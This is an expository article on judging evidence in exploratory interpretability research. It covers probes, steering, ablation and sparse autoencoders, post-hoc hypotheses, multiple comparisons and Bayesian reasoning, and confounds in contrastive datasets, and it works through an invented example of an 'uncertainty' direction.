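# Grading confidence in exploratory interpretability research: separating well-supported findings from post-hoc hypotheses

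## What exploratory interpretability research is and what it produces

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the internal workings of neural networks to explain what they have learned and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is needed because training leaves a large language model with billions of numerical parameters and no account of what any of them does.

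Much interpretability research is exploratory. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a neighbouring part of computer science, defines exploratory research as work without a set hypothesis that aims to find questions for later studies. Confirmatory research starts from a hypothesis specific enough that an experiment could definitively reject it. In exploratory interpretability research, a researcher runs inputs through a model, looks for patterns in the numbers it computes, and proposes meanings for those patterns. These proposals are the main product, and the evidence for the published ones varies widely. Some have survived experiments that could have refuted them, while others are simply the first interpretation that fitted the plotted data.

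### Layers, activations and directions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first converts each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for a pronoun can take in something from the noun it refers to. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in:

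vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses three open models with 32 to 48 layers, in which each activation has several thousand entries. The entries are unlabeled, and reading them one by one rarely helps because a single entry (a "neuron") often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

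Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations. In practice, a direction is a weighted mixture of an activation's entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to one direction. If so, multiplying an activation by the direction, entry by entry, and summing the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Adding the direction to the activation should also push the model's output towards the concept. Most of the common tools rely on this hypothesis, although Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and cite a good deal of work on representations that it describes badly.

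### The basic tools

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. The researcher assembles a contrastive dataset, that is, two sets of inputs that should differ in one property only, such as true and false statements. She runs the model on all of them, records the activation at a chosen layer (often at the last token), averages the activations within each set and takes the difference:

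direction = mean activation for true statements − mean activation for false statements

This is the difference-in-means direction. It isolates the concept if the two sets differ in nothing else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building such sets automatically, points out that in practice they often also differ in length, syntax or answer format.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, so a difference-in-means direction can itself serve as a probe. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC shows that the activation contains the information and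 that a simple formula can extract it. It does not show whether later layers use that information, which is why Barez and colleagues class ordinary probing as correlational evidence.

To learn what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs and observe how the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker did this with a direction for "unknown" on PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They sorted the questions each model got wrong by how often it repeated its wrong answer in five further attempts. Steering raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the wrong answer recurred at most twice, but by only 2 to 5 points where it recurred at least four times.

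The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers a model. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment using a continuous family of directions, with the difference in means at one end and, at the other, a direction that discounts variation among examples of the same class. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better merely because it was applied more strongly. In all three models, the best probe differed from the best steering direction, and steering worked better with directions nearer to the difference in means. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe can do well by using variation that correlates with a concept, even if changing that variation has little effect on the output.

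Ablation is the opposite of steering: the researcher removes something and looks for what breaks. The target may be a component, such as one of the parallel "heads" that make up an attention block, whose output the researcher sets to zero or to its average value. It may also be a direction. In that case she scales the direction to length one and subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

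new activation = activation − (score along the direction) × direction

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which applies the subtraction at every token position and in every layer. If a behaviour disappears, the model needed what the researcher removed, at least under the test conditions.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains it using a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on how models recall facts. Given a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, a model continues with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues ran the prompt normally and stored the activations. They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" fell sharply. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, each time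 restoring the stored activation at one layer and position, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The activations that mattered most were the feed-forward outputs at the name's tokens in early layers and the attention outputs at the final token in later layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves the fact at the name and then moves it to where the answer has to appear.

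All these tools start from a property or a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from one place in the model. It rewrites each activation as a much longer list, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

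loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the long list)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises active entries. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, and researchers call it a feature. Every activation is then approximately a sum of a few active features.

The features have no names when training ends. A researcher or an automated pipeline collects the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes what they have in common. A single training run can yield thousands of features, and each name is at first a guess. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders were designed for this kind of exploration, finding out which features exist. They consider a probe more direct when the researcher has already chosen a concept. They also warn that many extracted features may be illusory or may play no causal part in the model's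 behaviour.

### Nanda's four stages of research

How much evidence a guess like this needs depends on what the researcher is using it for. Neel Nanda's post *How I Think About My Research Process* (April 2025) sets out a scheme for this, dividing a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Nanda had by then supervised more than 20 papers, and he runs a team at Google DeepMind working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

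In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher tries to gain information and can start from a question as vague as what fine-tuning for chat changes inside a model. Understanding begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the special token that ends the user's turn. The goal at this stage is to find enough evidence to convince oneself. In distillation, the researcher reduces the work to a few claims and makes a case for each that would persuade a sceptical outsider, which Nanda considers a higher bar. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring, and they feel bad about lacking a clear hypothesis when nobody should expect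 one yet.

The standard of evidence rises as research moves from exploration to testing a hypothesis. During exploration, Nanda accepts qualitative data and single cases, even a long look at one prompt. Researchers usually don't yet know which questions are worth asking, so they learn more from fast, varied experiments than from careful ones. A false belief does little damage if the researcher moves quickly and keeps trying to disprove it. Too much doubt is also harmful, because a researcher who won't entertain an unproven idea never follows its implications far enough to design a good test of it. Once there is a hypothesis to test, Nanda wants quantitative evidence. If case studies are unavoidable, he wants them chosen at random, because it is easy to pick flattering ones without noticing, unless the claim is only that at least one example of something exists.

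Nanda thus accepts loose evidence on the condition that the researcher goes on to test the idea. A reader who finds the same idea in a finished paper cannot assume that it was tested. Later in the series, Nanda estimated that at least half of finished papers are "basically useless" because the researchers were not sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation of the results that was never tested. His estimate is an opinion, unsupported by any count of papers, but he reads and supervises a great deal of this work.

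### The uncertainty example

An invented example shows how an exploratory finding turns into a claim. A team wants to know whether a language model's activations differ between its correct and incorrect answers. The team asks the model several thousand factual questions, marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and records the activation at the last token of each answer in a middle layer. The team then subtracts the mean activation for incorrect answers from the mean for correct ones to get a "correctness" direction. When the team scores every answer along this direction, the correct answers mostly score higher.

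Then someone sorts the answers by score and reads the highest and lowest. The low end is full of hedged answers, such as "I'm not certain, but it may have been 1912" and "possibly Lisbon". Nobody had set out to study hedging. The team then steers the model along the direction while it answers more questions, and finds that it hedges more often when pushed towards the low end and less often when pushed towards the high end. In its project note, the team writes that "the model represents its own uncertainty".

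That sentence is a post-hoc hypothesis, an interpretation formed after seeing the results it is supposed to explain. It deserves less confidence than a prediction made in advance. The dataset is also a problem, because the team sorted the answers by correctness and hedged answers may be wrong more often.

A published study comes close to the invented case. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction for correctness in six open models, using activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The direction reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83 on held-out trivia questions but did little better than chance on a set of math word problems. Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", against the instructions in the prompt. The researchers had counted these replies as incorrect,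 and found that they clustered at the negative extreme of the direction, beyond the ordinary wrong answers. They write in the body of the paper that the direction "could also be interpreted as a confidence direction", but in the abstract that the same observation indicates that it "also captures confidence".

The invented team's note contains three claims:

1. The direction separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones.
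2. Steering along the direction changes how often the model hedges.
3. The direction represents the model's uncertainty.

The claims differ in strength. A direction could separate the two sets of answers but have no effect on hedging when the team adds it to the activations. It could also change how often the model hedges but represent something other than uncertainty, such as a cautious writing style.

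## Why a hypothesis formed after seeing the data deserves less confidence

The team in the uncertainty example noticed the hedged answers first and then named the direction based on them. If the team had predicted the hedging before sorting the answers, most scientists would count the same answers as stronger evidence, even though the answers and their scores would be identical. Part of the reason is that researchers who have seen their data try many labels until one fits, adapt the analysis to what they find, and sometimes present a guess as a prediction. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the order matters for any other reason.

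### Trying many labels

Suppose a team considers 20 labels for a direction, such as hedging, answer length, dates and place names, and that the scores are in fact unrelated to all of them. For each label, the team tests whether the answers that fit it score differently from the rest. It uses the conventional 5% threshold, at which a test finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. Each test therefore has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and so

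P(at least one false hit) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five labels and above 99% with 100. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The chance is lower when the labels overlap, as "hedged" and "long" do, because their tests tend to give the same result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives a real case described by Kish in 1959. Researchers compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment at school. They found several high correlations, but they had checked so many pairs that some were likely to turn up by chance. Pearson and Chandra Sekar had warned in 1936 that anyone who studies a sample closely is almost certain to find something exceptional in it, even if only chance is at work. The philosopher Deborah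 Mayo quotes their warning at the start of *Error Control is Necessary for Severity Control* (2018), a section of her book.

A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 labels, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the chance of any false hit falls back to just under 5%. But a researcher who reads through a sorted list of answers doesn't know how many labels she has tested, because she considers them in her head and drops most of them within seconds.

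Rubin (2017) argues that the count should include only repeated tests of the same null hypothesis, not tests of different ones. On this view, a team that tests the hedging label once has run one test, however many other labels it tried. This is correct for the hedging test alone, which still has a 5% chance of a false positive. But readers usually hear only about the label that passed. If 100 teams each tried 20 independent labels on directions with nothing to find, about 64 teams would have at least one label to report.

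### Adapting the analysis to the data

A researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write T for the result of a test, y for the data and φ for all the choices that go into an analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. They distinguish these procedures, among others:

- planned analysis: T(y; φ), with φ fixed in advance
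- forking paths: T(y; φ(y)), a single analysis that would have been different had the data been different
- fishing: T(y; φ₁), …, T(y; φ_J), with only the best result reported

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. The usual calculation assumes that the analysis was planned in advance. If the choice of analysis depended on the data, the calculation must also account for the analyses the researcher would have run on other data, which nobody knows. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers let the data guide their choice of analysis ("forking paths") and that very few try many analyses and report the best one ("fishing"). Researchers who hear this criticism tend to reply that they ran only one analysis, which is true but doesn't rule out that they would have run a different one on different data.

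Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy had taken the hypothesis from earlier work, and Gelman and Loken accept that they did not search the data for a significant result, but many choices in the analysis were still open. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but an effect for only one of the colours would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. In the same journal and year, Durante and colleagues compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the other days. Beall and Tracy reported an effect across all women, whereas Durante and colleagues, who were studying voting, reported opposite effects in single and married women. Both teams found statistically significant results in the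 comparisons they chose.

The invented team also made choices of this kind. It chose a layer, a token position, a rule for marking half-right answers, and how many answers to read at each end of the list. If the hedging had been clearer two layers later, the team would have reported that layer, and the choice would have seemed just as natural. Such choices can also change which components a researcher identifies as responsible for a behaviour.

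Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. Their examples are small psychology studies of noisy behaviour. An interpretability team can often run thousands of inputs through a model, so chance is a poor explanation for a strong pattern. But a large sample only supports the claim that the pattern exists. When two interpretations both predict the pattern, more of the same data does not help choose between them.

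### Presenting a guess as a prediction

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named the practice of "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a post-hoc hypothesis in a research report as if it had come before the results. The invented team could do this without changing any numbers, by beginning its note with "We hypothesised that the model represents its own uncertainty" and reporting the hedged answers as the outcome of a test. A reader would then assume that the hypothesis could have failed, when the team would have written about geography if the low end of the list had been full of place names.

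Researchers can do this without meaning to. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, point to hindsight bias and confirmation bias as causes. They study research on statistical methods, where, as in interpretability, researchers often introduce a method and evaluate it in the same paper. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they argue that most published studies of methods are essentially exploratory, even though some look confirmatory. They recommend treating exploratory and confirmatory research as ends of a continuum, since a single study can contain both.

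Kerr suspected that the costs of the practice exceed its benefits, but he conceded that the question was open. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes all twelve of the potential costs that Kerr listed. Why the practice should count as deception is also a philosophical puzzle. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted her results. The natural objection is that she overstates the support for her theory, but this makes sense only if fitting a theory to known results supports it less than predicting them does.

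### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a pattern should raise confidence in an interpretation. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. To calculate it, we multiply the prior of each possible explanation by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then add up the results.

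In the uncertainty example, the evidence is the cluster of hedged answers at the low end of the direction. The favoured explanation, that the direction represents the model's uncertainty, has a prior of 0.1. Named rivals share a prior of 0.3: the direction might track a cautious writing style, the length of the answer, or only correctness, if hedged answers are wrong more often. The remaining 0.6 is for explanations nobody has thought of. These numbers are invented but not unusual for an early guess.

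The pattern has a probability of 0.9 under the favoured reading. It also has a probability of 0.9 under the named rivals, since the team listed them precisely because they would produce the same pattern. Under the explanations nobody has thought of, it has a probability of 0.3. Then

P(pattern) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

P(favoured reading | pattern) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 0.17

Although the pattern fits the favoured reading almost perfectly, it raises that reading's probability only from 0.10 to 0.17. The named rivals rise from 0.30 to 0.50, so they remain three times as probable as the favoured reading.

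For a new test, the team instructs the model to answer in one word, so that the answers cannot differ in hedging and hardly differ in length. The team keeps only the correct answers, then asks each question ten more times. If the direction represents uncertainty, the answers that the model changes most often should have the lowest scores. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.8 under the favoured reading, 0.1 under the named rivals and 0.2 under the explanations nobody has thought of. If the team gets the result, the probability of the favoured reading rises to 0.53.

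| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the pattern | After the pattern | Probability of the new result | After the new result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (favoured) | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Named rivals | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Not yet thought of | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

The new result was slightly less likely under the favoured reading than the old pattern was, 0.8 against 0.9, but it supports that reading far more strongly. A result raises confidence in an interpretation only if it was less likely under the rivals. The old pattern was equally likely under the favoured reading and the named rivals, at 0.9, whereas the new result was eight times as likely under the favoured reading. The team also took a real risk, because the overall chance of getting the new result was only 0.25, and without it confidence in the favoured reading would have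 fallen to about 0.04.

The 0.6 in the table follows Nanda's advice that a researcher should normally keep most of the probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". If the team ignores this advice and considers only the favoured reading and the named rivals, their priors become 0.25 and 0.75. The pattern doesn't change these probabilities, and the new result raises the favoured reading to 0.73 instead of 0.53.

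The calculation's weak point is that nobody can work out what an unknown explanation would predict. If the new result had a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.2 under the explanations nobody has thought of, the probability of the favoured reading would reach only 0.35. A good test therefore needs a result that would be surprising in general, as well as under the listed rivals.

The conclusion can also depend on the prior. Gelman and Loken cite Bem's 2011 experiments on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. If every true success rate was equally probable beforehand, the probability that the real rate is above 50% is more than 99%. Gelman and Loken reject that prior because nobody had a record of producing such an effect reliably. Interpretability researchers rarely have a long record when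 they name a new direction, so their priors are largely a matter of judgement.

### Whether the order matters in itself

Bayes' rule has no term for when someone thought of a hypothesis. If two hypotheses have the same prior and make the evidence equally probable, they end up equally probable, even if one was formed before seeing the data and the other after. Philosophers of science have long argued from this starting point, and their terms are now fairly settled. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without that design, even if the data are older than the hypothesis. Einstein can thus count as having predicted the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades, because he seemingly did not use it to build general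 relativity.

Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them, though some philosophers have denied this. A simple counterexample from Howson, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is enough to refute their view. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and estimates the share of black tickets in the urn from the share she drew. The data support her estimate very well, even though she built it from them. A weaker position is that prediction is always better than accommodation, other things being equal. Dellsén notes that this is also widely criticised, because it gives a rather mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came about. Keynes made a similar complaint in 1921. He argued that people usually have some independent reason for a hypothesis they propose in advance, and that this reason gives the hypothesis its extra support, so a lucky guess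 gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

Most participants now hold that successful prediction is a sign of something else that is good about a hypothesis. In Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and forecasts heads for the hundredth. Another person calls all 100 tosses in advance, gets the first 99 right and has also called heads for the hundredth. Her forecast is far more credible, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so she very probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The difference in credibility then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern that the forecast relies on. Whether a hypothesis came before or after the data is therefore evidence about the method behind it, and it matters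 less when that method is visible.

In John Worrall's account, accommodated data can support a detail of a theory without supporting the theory itself. For example, physicists can use the light and dark fringes from a two-slit experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. Used in this way, the fringes support that wavelength on the condition that light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory. The hedged answers have a similar role in the uncertainty example. If the team already had good reason to think that the direction represents uncertainty, the answers would show which end stands for "uncertain", but they can't also provide that reason.

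### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation, or building a hypothesis to fit known data, is risky because data contain noise. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point in a noisy dataset, but it then fits the errors as well as the trend and predicts the next point badly. They suggest that accommodation is a problem only when the researcher's methods don't guard against this overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because the researcher can't have overfitted data that weren't used to build the hypothesis.

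Overfitting affects even the invented team's most modest claim, that the direction separates correct from incorrect answers. The team scored the same answers it had used to compute the direction. With thousands of entries in each activation, a difference in means will partly separate even two groups of answers chosen at random. The team has to repeat the scoring on answers it did not use to compute the direction. A verbal label can overfit too. "Hedged answers, early dates and Portuguese cities" may fit the low end of the list better than "hedged answers", but it will probably fit the next thousand questions worse.

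Mayo offers a more general criterion in her blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), where she argues that there is no evidence for a claim if researchers have done little or nothing to rule out the ways it may be false. A test is severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. This explains why it is sometimes legitimate to use the same data twice. A class average is calculated entirely from the exam scores, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. By contrast, a search through hundreds of pairs of infant experiences and later traits is very likely to find an impressive correlation whether or not any real one exists. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, concludes that whether a double use of data is admissible depends on the severity of the test. Hitchcock and Sober object that she defines severity differently in the two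 kinds of case, and she replies that both definitions express one idea.

Mayo's opponents include statisticians and philosophers who accept the likelihood principle, which says that data bear on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes those data. Rosenkrantz concluded in 1977 that it doesn't matter whether someone thought of a hypothesis beforehand or introduced it to explain known effects. Mayo (2025) responds to critics who conclude from the principle that severity should have no role in inference. The dispute makes less practical difference for a label chosen from a sorted list, because both sides can justify low confidence in it. Mayo would object that the team was almost certain to find some label that fitted. A Bayesian can reach the same low confidence by giving a low prior to any one label among dozens and recognizing that its rivals predict the pattern equally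 well.

### Objections to the exploratory–confirmatory distinction

The strictest rule, which comes from psychology, is that a test run on the data that inspired it has no confirmatory value. In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2012) observe that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see the data. This tempts them to adjust the analysis until they get the result they want. Such adjustments invalidate the common statistical tests, and readers can hardly tell how much the analysis changed. The paper argues that researchers should publicly register their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

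Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, agree that a result cannot support a hypothesis if it already forms part of the argument for it, since the reasoning would be circular. But a reader can detect this circularity by checking the argument, without knowing when the hypothesis was formed. They describe two ways the same dataset can legitimately support a post-hoc hypothesis. A researcher can form the hypothesis from one result and test it on a second, independent one. She can also derive the hypothesis from earlier theory and evidence, even if the result prompted her to look for the derivation.

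In Rubin and Donkin's best example, a researcher plans to compare self-esteem in men and women, then discovers that one of the five items on her questionnaire is badly worded and makes the scale unreliable, so she drops it. The unplanned comparison with four items is better evidence than the planned one with five. It is not circular, because she dropped the item for its effect on reliability, not on the difference between men and women. Unplanned tests also let researchers check rival explanations that occur to them only during the analysis. Dellsén adds that accommodation gives scientists less motive to falsify data, because they can fit the hypothesis to the data instead. Rubin and Donkin do not claim that exploratory tests are usually more compelling, only that some are.

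Their argument works better for an independent second result than for a derivation from older theory. A researcher who already knows the result can search for a theory that implies it, and a vague theory implies many results. Beall and Tracy derived their hypothesis from published work on sexual signalling, but Gelman and Loken showed that the same theory could easily have accommodated a result for red alone, a result for pink alone, or a difference between younger and older women. Even if a published argument isn't circular, it may not tell the reader which other outcomes the researcher would have counted as successes. Rubin and Donkin reply that readers will prefer better explanations to a derivation from weak premises, but somebody has to propose those explanations first.

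The invented team steered the model after reading the sorted answers, so it already has an independent second result. By Rubin and Donkin's standard, the change in hedging can count for or against the uncertainty reading. But how much it counts depends on what rival hypotheses predicted, and it does little to separate the uncertainty reading from its closest rival, a cautious writing style, because both predict the same change.

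Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, ask what should count as exploration, rather than whether a retrospective analysis can confirm a hypothesis. In their view, under the usual distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research, exploration is whatever researchers do to existing data without a prior hypothesis, and invalid statistics are excused if the report is labeled "exploratory". They compare this to sending explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment. In good exploration, they argue, researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment or model, make their assumptions explicit and keep their concepts open to revision.

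They also point out that data from an experiment designed for one hypothesis may be irrelevant to another. The hypothetical team sorted its answers by correctness and then drew a conclusion about uncertainty. It could have explored that idea better with a separate set of questions, chosen so that the model's uncertainty varied while correctness stayed the same. Carefully reporting when the idea arose does not make up for the lack of such a set.

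### How much a post-hoc origin should count

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Rubin and Donkin reject circular support, and Mayo accepts some cases of using the same data to form and test a hypothesis. Neither position implies that a hypothesis is false because it was formed after seeing the data. Gelman and Loken likewise say that the claims in the studies they criticise may be true, but that the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. In the worked example, the pattern raised the probability of the favoured reading, but only to 0.17.

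"Post-hoc" is therefore best read as a warning that nobody has yet run a test that the claim could have failed. The warning is useful because readers seldom have the information that Rubin and Donkin want them to judge by. Papers rarely list the labels their researchers dropped or the layers they would have reported instead. Without that information, readers can use the order of events as an easy but imperfect substitute. When a paper does include that information, or when somebody has tested the claim on new data against serious rival hypotheses, it hardly matters when the hypothesis was formed. If the invented team ran the one-word test and got the predicted result, the uncertainty reading would deserve the same confidence whether it came from a theory or from reading sorted answers.

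## What a contrastive dataset can and cannot show

The one-word test in the worked example was informative because the rival explanations predicted a different result. A contrastive dataset often cannot provide such a test, however many examples it contains. The direction a researcher computes from it mixes every property that differs between the two classes, so explanations based on different properties can all predict the same scores.

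### Why the direction is a mixture

Suppose that an activation is roughly a baseline plus one vector for each property of the input:

activation = baseline + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + noise

Here f_k is the vector that the model adds for property k, and c_k is 1 if the input has the property and 0 otherwise. The sum expresses the linear representation hypothesis. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) writes the same assumption as z = Ac, where c lists the concepts in a text and each column of the matrix A is the vector for one concept. Subtracting one activation from another cancels whatever the two texts have in common.

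Averaging over a class replaces each c_k with the share of inputs in that class that have property k. Subtracting one class average from the other then removes the baseline and, with enough inputs, most of the noise:

v = Σ_k Δ_k f_k, where Δ_k = share with property k in one class − share in the other

A property's contribution to v therefore depends on how much its frequency differs between the classes and on the length of its vector, which measures how strongly the model encodes it. The class names don't affect v, so even if a team calls the classes "incorrect" and "correct", v also contains any difference between them in text length, topic or style.

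Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the difference in means to every negative example brings the negatives closer to their positive counterparts, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This vector is optimal for the dataset used, so if the positive examples are also longer, it includes a component for length. A difference-in-means direction can therefore steer a model well without isolating the property it is named after.

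### The uncertainty example in numbers

The direction from correct to incorrect answers is the invented team's direction with the sign reversed. Suppose three properties differ between the classes and their vectors are perpendicular to one another.

| Property | Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Δ | Vector length | Contribution to v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
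| Hedging words | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.79 |
| Hard topic | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

Dividing each contribution by the length of v, √(1.0² + 1.8² + 1.0²) ≈ 2.29, gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The team built the dataset to study error, the only property that separates the classes perfectly, but v lies much closer to hedging words than to error.

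The scores are even more lopsided, because the length of a property's vector counts a second time when the team multiplies an activation by v. Hedging words add 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 to an answer's score, a hard topic adds 2.0 and an error adds only 1.0. On an easy topic, a correct but hedged answer scores 5.4, while a wrong answer without hedging scores 1.0. Sorting the answers by score therefore puts hedged ones at the top.

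If v encoded any of these three properties instead of uncertainty, the sorted list would still look the way the team found it, and steering along v would still add a hedging component to the activations.

The lengths in the table are invented, and the cosines depend on them. If the hedging vector had length 1 instead of 3, v would have a cosine of 0.65 with error and 0.39 with hedging. A researcher normally can't measure the lengths, because doing so requires the separate vectors she is trying to find.

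Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created such a mixture. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural topic proportions, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The mean-based direction from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic. Steering with the mean-based direction scored 0.565 when trained on the natural set and 0.306 when trained on the skewed set, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, fluency and instruction-following.

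### Why held-out accuracy does not help

Testing a direction on held-out answers guards against overfitting, but it does not reveal a confound that the held-out answers share. In the example, every answer with hedging words scores at least 5.4, and every answer without them scores at most 3.0. A classifier with its cutoff at 4.2, halfway between the two class averages, therefore detects only hedging words. It is still 80% accurate on held-out answers from the same dataset. Its accuracy would drop to 50% if hedging were equally common in both classes, and to 20% if the proportions were reversed.

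*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test on directions for grammatical number. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural subjects had a relative clause, as in "The grandfathers that the father visits". The paper then tests the directions on new examples with the same correlation, with no correlation and with the correlation reversed.

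| Classifier | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure alone (calculated) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression (GPT-2, layer 10) | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |

The difference-in-means classifier did almost exactly as well as one that used only sentence structure, and its scores were the same in all three language models. For harmful versus harmless prompts, where prompt style was the confound, the corresponding scores in Gemma were 94.7%, 69.3% and 44.0%, so this direction contained more of the intended concept. Someone who looked only at the first score would have rated the two directions about equally.

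A planted correlation of 95% is extreme, but ordinary data can have the same problem. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained ordinary probes on an image model to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each object, it also trained a second probe only on images without the object, using those the ordinary probe had wrongly accepted as positive examples. On held-out images, the second probes still detected the objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from the surroundings in which an object tends to appear.

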